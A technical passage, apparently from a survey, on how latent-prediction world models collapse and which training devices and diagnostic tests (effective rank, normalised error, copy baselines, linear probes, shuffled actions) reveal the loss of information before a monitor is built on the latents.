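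They then tested nonlinear encoders with 50 latent features on simulated robots. They measured the rank of the latents on batches of 512 inputs, starting from a full rank of 50. With a full gradient, the rank collapsed and the agents earned less reward. The collapse was worse on the robots with more sensor readings. Detached and EMA targets reduced the loss of rank but did not prevent it entirely.

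These agents also learned from reward, which the theorem does not cover, so the experiments do not isolate the prediction loss. Still, the agents within each comparison received the same reward signal and differed only in their treatment of the target. The experiments therefore support the practical advice to avoid full gradients, even if they can't show that it works for the reason given in the linear proof.

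A third set of experiments fits the theory less well. Across 20 grid-world tasks in which the agent saw only part of its surroundings and earned a reward only on success, EMA targets preserved the rank of the latents. Detached targets lost rank during training, though less than full gradients did. The theorem applies equally to detached and EMA targets, so it cannot explain the gap. A slow target may give the predictor time to catch up, bringing it closer to the optimal predictor that the proof assumes. Learning from rare rewards may also contribute to the loss of rank, because an agent trained without latent prediction lost rank too. Ni and colleagues recommend trying EMA targets first, and their results support this, but they did not test agents that learn from camera images.

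Full gradients have a further disadvantage when the environment is random. The average squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average target, plus the target's variance. A traffic light that is +1 or −1 at random adds an error of 1 that no forecast can avoid. Halving the light's scale in the latent cuts this error to 0.25, so a full gradient rewards the encoder for erasing the light. A stop-gradient treats the variance as a constant, which removes this reward. Ni and colleagues prove more generally that in a random environment, an encoder whose forecasts already match the average next latent can still receive a nonzero full gradient, while the stop-gradient is zero.

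### What the fixed matrix leaves open

ΦᵀΦ can stay fixed while an encoder collapses completely. Tang and colleagues use a two-state example in which the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. If the encoder's latent is a single number that starts at 1 for the first state and 0 for the second, then ΦᵀΦ = 1² + 0² = 1, and the optimal predictor has an average error of 0.095. Under their equations, the encoder moves to a latent of about 0.707 for both states. ΦᵀΦ is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the error is zero, but the latent no longer distinguishes the states.

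This is possible because ΦᵀΦ adds up squares without first subtracting the mean, so a constant feature counts as much as a varying one. This does less damage in a larger latent. If ΦᵀΦ has full rank, at most one combination of features can become constant, so an encoder with 192 features would still vary in at least 191 directions. But the variation in those directions can still shrink, because for the encoders in the theorem by Ni and colleagues, the fixed matrix describes the encoder's weights and not its latents. Suppose one input has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 0.0001. Moving a weight of 1 from the first input to the second leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, but it cuts the variance of the latent by a factor of ten thousand.

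The theorem also implies that an encoder that starts collapsed stays collapsed. A randomly initialised encoder usually has varied features, and the stop-gradient helps to keep them. But if an engineer adds a stop-gradient to an encoder that has already lost half its directions, ΦᵀΦ stays at its reduced rank under the same equation.

A fixed ΦᵀΦ also does not determine which facts about the world the features describe, because the columns can rotate from one set of facts to another. A second theorem by Tang and colleagues partly explains which features the encoder learns in environments where every move is as likely as its reverse. Suppose a feature's expected next value is λ times its present value. A feature that never changes has λ = 1, and one whose next value is unpredictable and averages zero has λ = 0. Training moves the encoder towards the features with the largest λ², or at least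 never away from them.

That preference can produce selective collapse. If each episode has one of ten fixed backgrounds, the features that identify the background all have λ = 1 and can fill a latent of ten numbers. An encoder that represents only these features can reach the best possible value of the objective while ignoring everything that moves, and ΦᵀΦ can stay constant throughout training. This agrees with the experiments in which JEPA models copied a fixed background and ignored the moving dot, although those models used other safeguards and also received the actions.

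Training may not get that far. Tang and colleagues found starting points from which the encoder gets stuck on a mixture of features. When they simulated random environments without the symmetry between moves and their reverses, the objective usually improved a great deal, but not always steadily. In one three-state environment, designed to be difficult, it hardly moved from its initial value. Inferring an encoder's contents from the theory would therefore be risky.

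### Collapse with both devices in place

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an encoder with very small weights will grow or shrink to zero when the predictor is not optimal. Its linear JEPA has both a stop-gradient and an EMA target, and predicts the latent of a full data record from a partly hidden copy.

The answer is easiest to see for a single feature. Let x be the visible input and y the full one, with a the average of x² and c the average of xy. The best predictor weight is p* = c/a. If the target network has caught up with the encoder, the encoder weight changes at the rate

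dw/dt = a · p · (p* − p) · w

For positive p, the encoder grows if p is below p*, shrinks if p is above it, and stays the same size if they are equal. The last case is Tang and colleagues' result for one feature. De Melo Costa and colleagues express the condition through a ratio μ, which here equals p*/p, and a feature escapes collapse when μ is above 1.

This condition does not depend on the speed of the EMA. With a = 1, c = 0.9 and p = 1, the predictor weight is about 11% too large and μ is 0.9. For these values, the table gives the eventual halving time of the latents at several values of β, the speed at which the target follows the encoder. The times come from the equation in *Drive vs. Decay*, and one unit of time is 1/(learning rate) updates.

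| Speed of the target network, β | Time for the latents to halve |
|---|---|
| No delay | 7 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 699 |

The latents vanish in every row. A slower target postpones the collapse, which helps only if the predictor improves in the meantime. If p falls to 0.9 while the latents are still a reasonable size, the shrinking stops. But the predictor's gradient shrinks along with the latents, falling to about a hundredth when they shrink to a tenth of their size. De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that, close to collapse, the predictor hardly changes in the time the encoder takes to collapse or recover, so the predictor's initial scale can determine which happens.

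They tested this prediction in more than 800 runs with linear encoders on tabular data. Among the runs that left most of each record visible, those with a small initial predictor ended with an average effective rank of 16.3 and a normalised accuracy of 0.872 on a classification test. Those with a large initial predictor ended with a rank of 5.9 and an accuracy of 0.586, even though their average prediction loss was lower (0.031, compared with 0.098).

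The ratio μ predicts collapse less well once the networks are nonlinear. De Melo Costa and colleagues trained transformer models on two of the tabular datasets and found that the standard version collapsed even in settings that should have been safe according to μ. In those settings, its effective rank fell from 7.1 to 4.2, its loss rounded to 0.000 and its accuracy was 28.2%. They then changed the predictor so that it initially passed its input through almost unchanged. The rank rose to 12.5 and the accuracy to 43.3%, while the loss ended at 0.457. When they froze this new predictor at its starting point, the representation collapsed and the whole gain disappeared. The predictor therefore had to keep learning as well as start well, which fits Tang and colleagues' emphasis on an up-to-date predictor.

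### Current practice

Reinforcement learning methods differ in how they treat the target. In a comparison of 13 earlier methods and families of methods, Ni and colleagues list six with detached targets, four with EMA targets and three that let the full gradient through. Methods in the last group often have other protection against collapse. For example, one family also reconstructs the observation, and another method's developers added loss terms after they saw collapse when rewards were scarce.

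More recent work still treats the two kinds of stopped target as alternatives. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) train agents to reach goals by imitating recorded behaviour, and train the encoder to predict the latent of a state a random number of steps ahead. They define the target as either an EMA copy or a stop-gradient. The prediction loss is added to the imitation loss, so the encoder must also support choosing actions. LeWorldModel, by contrast, has no separate target network and depends on its regulariser to keep the latents varied.

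## Regularisers and extra training signals that keep information in the latents

Stop-gradients and target networks protect an encoder by restricting how training changes it. The main alternative is to add a loss term that a collapsed encoder cannot minimise. Some of these terms, called regularisers, depend only on how spread out the latents are across a batch of images. Others require the latents to contain specific information, such as what is needed to recover the agent's last action.

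A regulariser needs no labels and suits almost any data, but it does not specify what the latents should describe. An extra training signal partly determines this, and therefore also affects what a monitor built on the latents can track.

### VICReg sets a minimum spread

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced VICReg in 2022 for learning from images. Its variance term penalises features that vary too little, and its covariance term penalises duplicates. For a latent with D features, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, write the two terms as

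variance term = (1/D) · Σ max(0, 1 − standard deviation of feature i)

covariance term = (1/D) · Σ (covariance of features i and j)², over all i ≠ j

(They also add 0.0001 to each variance, which barely changes the values.)

The variance term stops an encoder from lowering its error by shrinking its latents, provided that the term has enough weight. Suppose every feature starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the prediction error is 0.25. If the encoder multiplies all latents by s and the predictor adjusts, the error becomes 0.25s² and the variance term becomes 1 − s. With a weight w on the variance term, the total loss is

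0.25s² + w(1 − s)

If the weight w is at least 0.5, shrinking the latents never lowers the total loss. If w is smaller, the loss is lowest at a scale of s = 2w. With w = 0.1, the latents shrink to a fifth of their intended size and the prediction error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, although the forecasts are no better. Any positive weight prevents complete collapse in this example, but a weight below 0.5 does not preserve the intended spread.

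The covariance term penalises only linear dependence between features. If x is symmetric around zero, x and x² have zero covariance, so an encoder can use x² as a second feature without penalty, even though it adds no information.

PLDM, a world model built on VICReg, has seven loss terms. Maes and colleagues report that its training curves are noisy and that tuning its six adjustable loss weights takes a lot of compute.

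### SIGReg prescribes the whole distribution

SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the latents towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Comparing the latents with a Gaussian directly in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects them onto random directions. Each projection turns a latent into a single number h, and SIGReg tests the distribution of h separately for each direction. This is valid because a distribution that matches the Gaussian along every direction must match it as a whole (the Cramér–Wold theorem).

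The test uses averages of sines and cosines. If h has a standard Gaussian distribution, then for any number t the average of cos(th) is e^(−t²/2) and the average of sin(th) is zero. The penalty at t is therefore

(average of cos(th) − e^(−t²/2))² + (average of sin(th))²

SIGReg's full test combines many values of t. At t = 1, the penalty is 0 for a standard Gaussian, 0.155 if every latent is zero, 0.076 for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.222 for one with a standard deviation of 2. SIGReg thus penalises latents that spread too far as well as too little, whereas VICReg's variance term sets only a minimum spread.

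LeWorldModel's loss is the squared error in predicting the next latent plus 0.1 times the SIGReg term, which is averaged over 1,024 random directions. Gradients flow through both the prediction and the target, so only SIGReg keeps the latents from collapsing together.

Maes and colleagues found that the number of random directions hardly matters, which makes tuning simpler because only one weight is left to set. LeWorldModel's latents also contained more readable information than PLDM's. On PushT, a linear probe's estimates of the block's angle correlated with the true angle at 0.902 for LeWorldModel and 0.745 for PLDM.

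LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM on TwoRoom, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that the environment has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. Two numbers are enough to describe the agent's position in the two rooms, but SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards full variance in all 192 directions.

Neither regulariser depends on which facts the latent directions encode. The table shows the results of applying them to the four encoders from the puck example, assuming that the puck's position (x, y) and the background brightnesses (u, v) are independent standard Gaussians.

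| Encoder output | VICReg variance term | VICReg covariance term | SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y): puck position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0): complete collapse | 0.99 | 0 | above 0 |
| (x + y, x + y): dimensional collapse | 0 | 4 | above 0 |
| (u, v): selective collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both regularisers reject complete and dimensional collapse. The encoder that ignores the puck gets the same perfect score as the one that tracks it.

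### Recovering the action from two latents

An inverse-dynamics model receives the latents of two successive images and estimates the action taken between them. If the encoder outputs a constant, the best estimate is the average action, and the mean squared error equals the variance of the actions. The error can be lower only if the latents carry information about what the agent did.

In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) use an inverse-dynamics error as their only protection against collapse. They add this error, with a weight, to the usual prediction error, and the encoder receives gradients from both. They first trained the model on images of a dot that moves by the amount the action specifies. The latent had 64 dimensions, but almost all its variance lay in two directions, and a grid of dot positions mapped to a nearly square grid in that plane. Requiring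 a high effective rank would have ruled out this encoder, even though it had recovered the whole state.

They then added a second dot that moved at random. The number of directions in use still matched the number that the agent controlled, so the encoder had dropped the random dot. The same pressure should help with the fixed backgrounds that caused the VICReg and SimCLR models to fail, because a fixed background carries no information about the action. The drawback for a monitor is that it would miss changes in anything the agent does not influence. For example, if the random dot began to follow new rules, the prediction error would not change.

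The latents are less certain to keep information about objects that the agent influences only occasionally. In PushT, the agent's movement alone reveals much of the action, so the inverse loss only weakly trains the encoder to represent the block. The model still plans well on PushT, which requires knowing where the block is. Perhaps contact with the block changes the agent's movement enough that encoding the block helps recover the action.

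Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, point out that an inverse model given both full latents can sometimes predict the action without comparing them. If the training data come from an agent that always heads for the centre, for example, the agent's position is enough to predict its action. Delta-JEPA gives the inverse model only the difference between the latents, so that difference has to encode the action. Its decoder recovers five successive actions from the difference between latents five steps apart.

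The table compares each method's planning success with LeWorldModel's. The figures for Sensorimotor World Models come from an independent evaluation in *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), while those for Delta-JEPA come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of their own method.

| Task | LeWorldModel (Zeng and colleagues) | Sensorimotor World Model | LeWorldModel (Zhang and colleagues) | Delta-JEPA |
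|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 83.2% | 100% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Cube | 69.7% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 79.3% |
| PushT | 84.5% | 85.8% | 84.5% | 89.1% |
| Reacher | 82.3% | 73.2% | 79.9% | 81.3% |

Both methods improve greatly on TwoRoom and Cube. The differences on PushT and Reacher are smaller, and the Sensorimotor World Model is 9 points worse on Reacher. LeWorldModel's score on TwoRoom differs by 8 points between the two evaluations, so these figures are not a reliable basis for ranking the two inverse-dynamics methods.

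### Reconstruction, rewards and simulator states

Older world models use other signals. Ivashkov and colleagues write that the Dreamer models train a decoder to rebuild the image from the latent, while the TD-MPC models drop the decoder and learn from rewards.

Reconstruction trains the encoder to keep anything that covers many pixels, including lamps and backgrounds that an inverse-dynamics model would drop. This suits a monitor with a broad scope, but it preserves small objects poorly, as Murphy's example of the neglected ball showed.

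Reward prediction preserves information that affects the reward, but how strongly it does so depends on how often rewards vary. If the reward is 1 on one step in a hundred and 0 otherwise, a model with a constant encoder can predict 0.01 every time and have a mean squared error of 0.0099, so the reward loss does little to prevent collapse. Even with frequent rewards, the encoder may merge two situations that lead to the same reward, and a monitor will miss a change from one to the other.

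In a simulator, an engineer can also train the latents to predict the true physical state. Zeng and colleagues added this signal to LeWorldModel and kept SIGReg. Success rose by 11 points on Cube and 13 on TwoRoom, but fell by 2 on PushT and 15 on Reacher. Training the latents to encode the physical state can therefore still hurt performance, perhaps because the added loss competes with the prediction loss.

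### A healthy spread can hide weak action information

SIGReg and VICReg evaluate a batch of latents without using the actions that produced them. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVL-JEPA* that such a penalty cannot detect the loss of information about the effects of actions. If the images are diverse, the latents can have the required distribution even when different actions lead to nearly identical forecasts.

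One test of LeWorldModel used the same 12 candidate action sequences in each of 100 TwoRoom states, and a simulator computed where each sequence led. If the latents represented the consequences well, sequences with very different outcomes should have very different forecasts. The rank correlation between differences in outcome and differences in forecast was only 0.35. Adding an action-recovery loss and training on slightly noisy images raised it to 0.53. With stronger noise in the camera image, LeWorldModel's success rate on PushT fell to 15.3%, while the modified model, which also retains SIGReg, reached 81.5%.

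Zeng and colleagues measured three related failures in LeWorldModel. The first test checks whether the latents separate physical states. It compares a reference image with one image from a physically similar state and one from a very different state, and counts a failure if the very different state's latent is at least as close to the reference latent as the similar state's is. The appearance test takes comparisons the model gets right and counts how many become wrong when all the images change in brightness, tint or texture. The action test counts how often forecasts fail to reflect clear physical differences between the outcomes of different actions.

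| Failure rate in LeWorldModel | Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating physical states | 45.5% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Keeping the order after a change in appearance | 19.6% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 9.9% |
| Reflecting the outcomes of different actions | 14.5% | 14.1% | 15.5% | 6.6% |

If latent distance were unrelated to physical distance, the first row would be 50%. Three of the four tasks are close to 50%.

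Zeng and colleagues call these failures forms of collapse, but that term implies more loss of information than the tests can show. Probes by Maes and colleagues recovered the agent's position in PushT almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latents. Information can be present in a latent and still contribute little to distances. Suppose the latents have a variance of 1 in each of 192 directions, and the puck's position occupies two of them. A predictor that is perfect in every other direction but always predicts the puck's average position has an expected squared error of 2, about 1% of the total variance. A monitor could miss that error among ordinary errors in the other directions, even though a probe would easily recover the puck's position.

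In one failed plan on Cube, the robot left the cube 10 cm from its goal, although another plan would have brought it within 1.5 cm. The encoder placed the worse outcome closer to the goal image. Prediction error would not reveal this fault, which lies in the encoder's distances, because an accurate forecast of either outcome would have a low error.

In the other failed plan, the model predicted a final latent at a squared distance of 2.87 from the goal latent, but the actual final latent was at 227.16. By the triangle inequality, the squared prediction error was at least 179. Always predicting the average latent would give a squared error of about 192 if the latents exactly matched SIGReg's target distribution. A monitor that checked the full planned sequence would have measured a very large error.

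Zeng and colleagues added five losses, only one of which needs simulator states. The losses reduced all three failure rates on Cube, and average success over the four tasks rose from 79.9% to 86.5%. On Reacher, planning did not improve even though the encoder separated physical states much better.

### Low rank with the regulariser switched on

A regulariser can also fail to spread out the latents. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained image encoders by combining SIGReg with a loss for predicting hidden parts of an image and a loss that pulls together the latents of two altered copies of the same image. The latents had 256 features, but their effective rank ended at 9.4, compared with 54.3 without the loss that pulls copies together. The researchers attribute the low rank to that loss outweighing SIGReg, which had a weight of 0.05. Raising SIGReg's weight increased the rank but reduced accuracy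 on a classification test.

Other results in the same experiment weaken this explanation. SIGReg alone produced an effective rank of 7.3, with no other loss to outweigh it. Removing SIGReg from the low-rank combination gave a reported rank of 164.5, even though the paper describes that run as collapsed. These results show that a nonzero regulariser weight does not guarantee a healthy rank, but they come from image models without actions, so they provide little evidence about how often world models fail.

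In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel itself from ten random seeds on four tasks at once. They inspected the encoder's output before the projector, a small network that turns that output into the final latent. They called a run collapsed if differences between images made up less than 5% of the output's energy, and degraded if they made up 5% to 50%. Flash and MATH are two software implementations of the transformer's attention.

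| Training | Normal | Degraded | Collapsed | Planning success | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, MATH | 0 | 10 | 0 | 32.0% | 0.744 |
| SIGReg, Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 31.9% | 0.995 |
| No regulariser, Flash | 0 | 0 | 10 | 24.1% | 6.377 |
| SIGReg and SADL, Flash | 10 | 0 | 0 | 65.0% | 0.017 |

The seed counts were taken at the end of training, after two epochs, and the last two columns after one. The low success rates partly reflect this short training. Qiao and colleagues trained LeWorldModel for ten epochs on each task and measured success rates between 73% and 96%. The seed counts show that two runs with the same settings can end differently, but two epochs are too few to conclude that a fully trained LeWorldModel usually remains degraded.

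Sun and colleagues propose that the cause is batch normalisation in the projector, which subtracts each feature's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If the encoder outputs (100, 1) for one image and (100, −1) for another, the second feature becomes +1 and −1 after normalisation. If that feature shrinks to 0.01 and −0.01, the normalised values stay the same, so SIGReg, which is applied after the projector, does not change. After one epoch, differences between images made up only 3–5% of the energy before the projector, but 30–42% after it. SADL penalises the encoder's own output when it varies less than the final latents require.

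In these runs the collapsed models had the highest prediction loss, the opposite of what happened when Min and colleagues removed the regulariser. Batch normalisation may be the cause, because it amplifies any small differences that remain, including noise. A high prediction error is therefore not evidence that an encoder has avoided collapse.

### A fixed scale in coordinates that can still move

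When SIGReg succeeds, it fixes the scale of the latents, which makes raw errors easier to compare between training runs. An encoder cannot multiply all its latents by 10 without a large penalty, so an error of 5 in one run and an error of 5 in another are at least measured on latents of similar size. VICReg gives a weaker assurance because it sets no upper limit on the scale, although the prediction loss discourages unnecessary growth.

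An inverse dynamics loss does not fix the scale of the latents. If the encoder shrinks every latent by a factor of 10, the inverse model can multiply its inputs by 10 and recover the actions equally well, while the squared prediction error falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Finite networks and limited training time make extreme shrinkage unlikely, but raw errors from Sensorimotor World Models or Delta-JEPA still need to be divided by the variance of the targets before they can be compared across training runs.

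Even the scale that SIGReg gives the latents is relative to the training data. Suppose a robot's positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre and the encoder stores position in one feature with variance 1. An unexpected slip of half a metre gives a squared error of 0.25. If the robot later works in a larger area and the standard deviation of its positions doubles, retraining with SIGReg halves the amount that feature changes per metre. The same slip then gives a squared error of 0.0625.

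SIGReg also does not fix the coordinates of the latents. If the cart's position s has a standard Gaussian distribution, then −s does too, so SIGReg does not penalise the sign flip that raised the prediction error without any change in the cart. More generally, a rotated standard Gaussian is still a standard Gaussian. A world model that keeps training under SIGReg can therefore change the latent of every image while its regulariser stays at zero.

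## Testing for collapse before trusting a low error

An engineer has to test an encoder directly before building a monitor on it, because a low prediction error and a low regularisation penalty do not show what information the encoder has kept.

The total training loss is also an unreliable guide to collapse. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) compare world models for environments with partly hidden state and argue that with regularisers such as VICReg, the total loss levels off near the same value whether or not the encoder has collapsed. Their claim seems too strong for complete collapse, which VICReg's variance term penalises heavily, but it fits selective collapse, where every term of the loss can reach zero.

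The tests need a fixed set of transitions, each with an image, an action and the next image. They should come from whole episodes that the model never saw in training, because images from one episode share a background. A few thousand transitions should be enough for a latent of a few hundred numbers. (Xu and colleagues used sets of 4,096 samples.) If the set stays the same for every checkpoint, any change in a reading comes from the model. The engineer then works through six steps:

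1. Measure the variance of each latent dimension.
2. Compute the effective rank, which measures how many directions the latents use.
3. Divide the prediction error by the variance of the target latents to get the normalised error.
4. Compare the prediction error with that of a predictor that copies the current latent.
5. Fit a linear probe for each state variable whose true value is known.
6. Shuffle the actions between transitions and measure the error again.

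The table shows the results of these tests on the four encoders from the puck example, each with an exact predictor. In each direction, the puck's position after a push has a variance of 1 and the push has a variance of 0.1. Each background brightness has a variance of 1. These quantities are independent, except that each push contributes to the position after it.

| Test | (x, y): puck position | (0, 0): complete collapse | (x + y, x + y): dimensional collapse | (u, v): selective collapse |
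|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each dimension | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Effective rank | 2 | undefined | 1 | 2 |
| Normalised error | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised error of copying | 0.1 | undefined | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probe R² for x and for y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Normalised error with shuffled actions | 0.2 | undefined | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the probe separates the healthy encoder from all three collapsed ones, and it is also the only test that requires the true state.

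### Variance per latent dimension

Complete collapse brings the variance of every dimension close to zero. Since the scale of the latents is arbitrary, the variance has to be compared with their overall size. Sun and colleagues do this by measuring the share of the latents' energy (their average squared length) that comes from differences between observations.

Suppose an encoder outputs (100, 1) for half of the images and (100, −1) for the other half. The coordinates have variances 0 and 1, and the energy (mean squared norm) is 10,001, so variance makes up about 0.01% of the energy. A share this small is a warning, but it does not prove that the encoder has lost information. The second coordinate still distinguishes the two halves, and subtracting 100 from the first would raise the share to 100% without adding any information.

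Measuring the variance at both the encoder's output and the final latent helps, because batch normalisation between the two can hide a lack of variation. The variance test misses selective collapse, and it also misses dimensional collapse when several dimensions have the same value as each other, as in the third column of the table.

Engineers should check variance before effective rank. When Sun and colleagues trained LeWorldModel without a regulariser, its encoders collapsed completely, yet their median effective rank was 69.4, compared with 52.7 for healthy encoders. Differences between observations made up less than a millionth of the representations' energy, so the rank reflected numerical noise. If the variance is that small, the engineer should treat the encoder as collapsed, whatever its effective rank.

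### Effective rank

To compute the effective rank, take the covariance matrix of the latents and find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the latents' principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four equal eigenvalues have shares of 0.25 each. The entropy is ln 4, so the effective rank is 4.0. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary matrix rank is 4 in both cases because it counts every direction with nonzero variance.

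Multiplying all latents by the same constant does not change the effective rank, but rescaling only one feature does. Two independent features with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. If the encoder multiplies one of them by 10, the effective rank drops to 1.06, although both features are still there. This is useful in a monitor because the low-variance feature also contributes little to the squared error.

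Papers define effective rank differently. De Melo Costa and colleagues compute the shares from the singular values of the matrix of latents, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues if the latents have a mean of zero. The shares in the second example then become about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the effective rank rises from 1.18 to 2.23, which is enough to pass a threshold of 2 that the same latents would fail under the other definition.

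A covariance matrix estimated from N observations has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so a small batch limits the rank that can be measured.

Effective rank detects dimensional collapse but misses selective collapse.

### Why the observations must be new to the model

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, report that effective rank rose on training data but fell on validation data. They trained a JEPA model to predict the latents of hidden words from the rest of a sentence, using 90,000 English sentences for training and 10,000 for validation. On the validation sentences, the effective rank settled near 4.66 after about 2,000 steps, spiked at step 9,340 and then fell to 1.57. On the training sentences, it rose to between 494 and 545.

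The model was giving new sentences almost identical directions in latent space, with an average cosine similarity close to 1, even though the training data alone would have suggested that the representation was becoming richer. Dinh and Vo attribute the gap between training and validation ranks to the model memorising noise in its training batches while losing its structure on new data. The comparison of the two ranks comes from one run, but the validation rank also ended near 1 in five further runs, each with a different sample of sentences.

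This was a language model without actions, and Dinh and Vo argue that text is especially prone to the problem because many different words can fill the same gap. A world model may therefore show a smaller difference between training and validation data. Still, a monitor runs on new observations, so its encoder has to work on those.

The same study shows that an effective rank means little on its own. Dinh and Vo trained an image model that they consider healthy, and its rank settled between 4.7 and 4.85 in a latent of 1,280 numbers. The text model had nearly the same validation rank before it collapsed. The collapsed encoder in the study by Xu and colleagues had a higher rank, 24. It is therefore useful to compare a model's rank with that of its earlier checkpoints, or with that of a healthy model trained on the same task.

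### Normalised error

Dividing the prediction error by the variance of the targets gives a normalised error of 0 for a perfect predictor and 1 for one that always outputs the average target.

Dividing the prediction error by the variance of the latents exposes an encoder that lowers its error by shrinking its latents. If every latent shrinks to a tenth of its size, the raw squared error and the variance both fall to a hundredth of what they were, so the normalised error does not change.

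A low normalised error does not rule out an encoder that keeps only one easily predicted feature. Suppose the puck's final position has a variance of 1 in each direction, of which 0.05 comes from random slips. With an encoder that tracks the puck, the best predictor has a normalised error of 0.05. A second encoder ignores the puck and keeps only the brightness of a lamp, which has a variance of 1 and changes between images by random amounts with a variance of 0.01. Its normalised error is about 0.01, so it looks five times better than the encoder that tracks the puck.

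A single normalised error can also hide a failure in directions with little variance. For example, the four principal directions of a set of latents might hold 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the variance. If the predictor is exact in the first direction and always outputs the average in the other three, the normalised error is 0.03. Normalising each direction's error by its own variance reveals the failure, giving errors of 0, 1, 1 and 1.

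### A predictor that copies the current latent

The copy baseline predicts that the next latent will equal the current one. For the lamp encoder, copying has a normalised error of 0.01, about the same as the trained predictor, so the predictor has learned almost nothing except that lamps change slowly. For the healthy encoder, copying predicts neither the push nor the slip, so its normalised error is 0.15, three times the trained predictor's. Comparing the predictor with the copy baseline can therefore reveal slow-feature collapse that normalised error alone does not.

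If the model has a separate target network, that network should also supply the copied latent. Otherwise, the difference between the two encoders inflates the copying error and makes the trained predictor look better than it is.

A healthy encoder can also fail this test if very little happens between two images. Xu and colleagues point out that a target too near in time closely resembles the current observation. The remedy is to predict further ahead or to use transitions in which something moves.

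The trained predictor should clearly beat both the copy baseline and a baseline that always predicts the average. When a feature changes at random, a predictor with no information about the next value can still beat copying. For example, if a feature takes an independent value at every step with a variance of 1, copying has an average squared error of 2, while always predicting the average has an error of 1.

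Xu and colleagues also used copying to check whether a robot's prediction error carried useful information. They scored 5,200 simulated episodes by the error early in each episode, then measured how often a failed episode scored higher than a successful one. This happened in 61.8% of pairs with the trained predictor, averaged over 24 checkpoints, and in 50.8% with copying, close to the 50% expected by chance. The signal was therefore modest but depended on what the predictor had learned.

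Comparing against the copy baseline doesn't detect dimensional collapse. In the puck example, copying is equally bad for the encodings (x, y) and (x + y, x + y), so the trained predictor beats it by the same margin on both.

### Linear probes for known state variables

A linear probe estimates a state variable, such as the position of a block, as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. The engineer freezes the encoder, fits the probe on some of the held-out episodes and scores it on the rest. The score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variable's variance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

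Collapse can also produce intermediate scores. The dimensionally collapsed puck encoder represents x + y perfectly and x − y not at all, yet its R² is 0.5 for both x and y, which might pass for a mediocre but usable result. Probing combinations of variables, or checking which errors occur together, would reveal the missing dimension.

Probes are the most direct test for selective collapse. In PushT, an encoder might represent the agent but not the block. Its latents could still vary widely in many directions, and its predictor could beat copying and respond to actions, because the actions move the agent, but a probe for the block's position would fail.

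A low probe score can have a harmless cause. For example, if an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine, a linear probe for the angle itself will do badly, while probes for the sine and cosine will succeed. A high score should exceed that of an untrained encoder, because even random weights preserve some information.

Probing the forecasts as well as the encodings helps locate a fault. Radha and Goktas compared their own model with one built on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in a simulated spring system whose velocity was hidden. Probes recovered the velocity about equally well from both encoders, with an R² of 0.901 for their model and 0.894 for the LSTM. In a separate test, probes of forecasts one step ahead had a lower R² than probes of the encoded real observations, by 0.02 for their model and 0.41 for the LSTM. But at five steps, the horizon both models were trained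 on, the LSTM's R² was only 0.01 lower. This test should therefore use the horizon the model was trained on.

The main weakness of probes is that they test only labeled variables. If nobody recorded the state of the lamp, no probe will show whether the encoder kept it. Even when a probe scores well, the variable may have little effect on the prediction error.

### Shuffled actions

The last test replaces each transition's action with one from another transition and leaves the images unchanged. The error should rise if the latents represent what the agent controls and the predictor uses the action. In the puck example, it rises from 0 to 0.2 for the healthy encoder and stays at 0 for the encoder that keeps only the background. It also rises to 0.2 for the dimensionally collapsed encoder, so this test does not detect dimensional collapse.

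Shuffling the actions is better than replacing them all with zeros, because it preserves the overall mix of actions. The choice affects the result. Radha and Goktas tested whether their model's forecasts revealed the direction of the hidden velocity five steps later. The forecasts gave the right direction 77.0% of the time with the correct actions, 73.3% with no actions, 68.5% with shuffled actions and 63.9% with wrong ones.

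A flat result can come from a fault in either the encoder or the predictor. In the same test, the LSTM model scored 53.0% under every condition, which is the score for always giving the more common answer. Radha and Goktas then trained a larger LSTM. A probe on its target latents was right 86.7% of the time, so the encoder had kept the velocity. The model's forecasts were right only 47.9% of the time with the correct actions and 48.7% with shuffled ones, so the predictor had lost this information.

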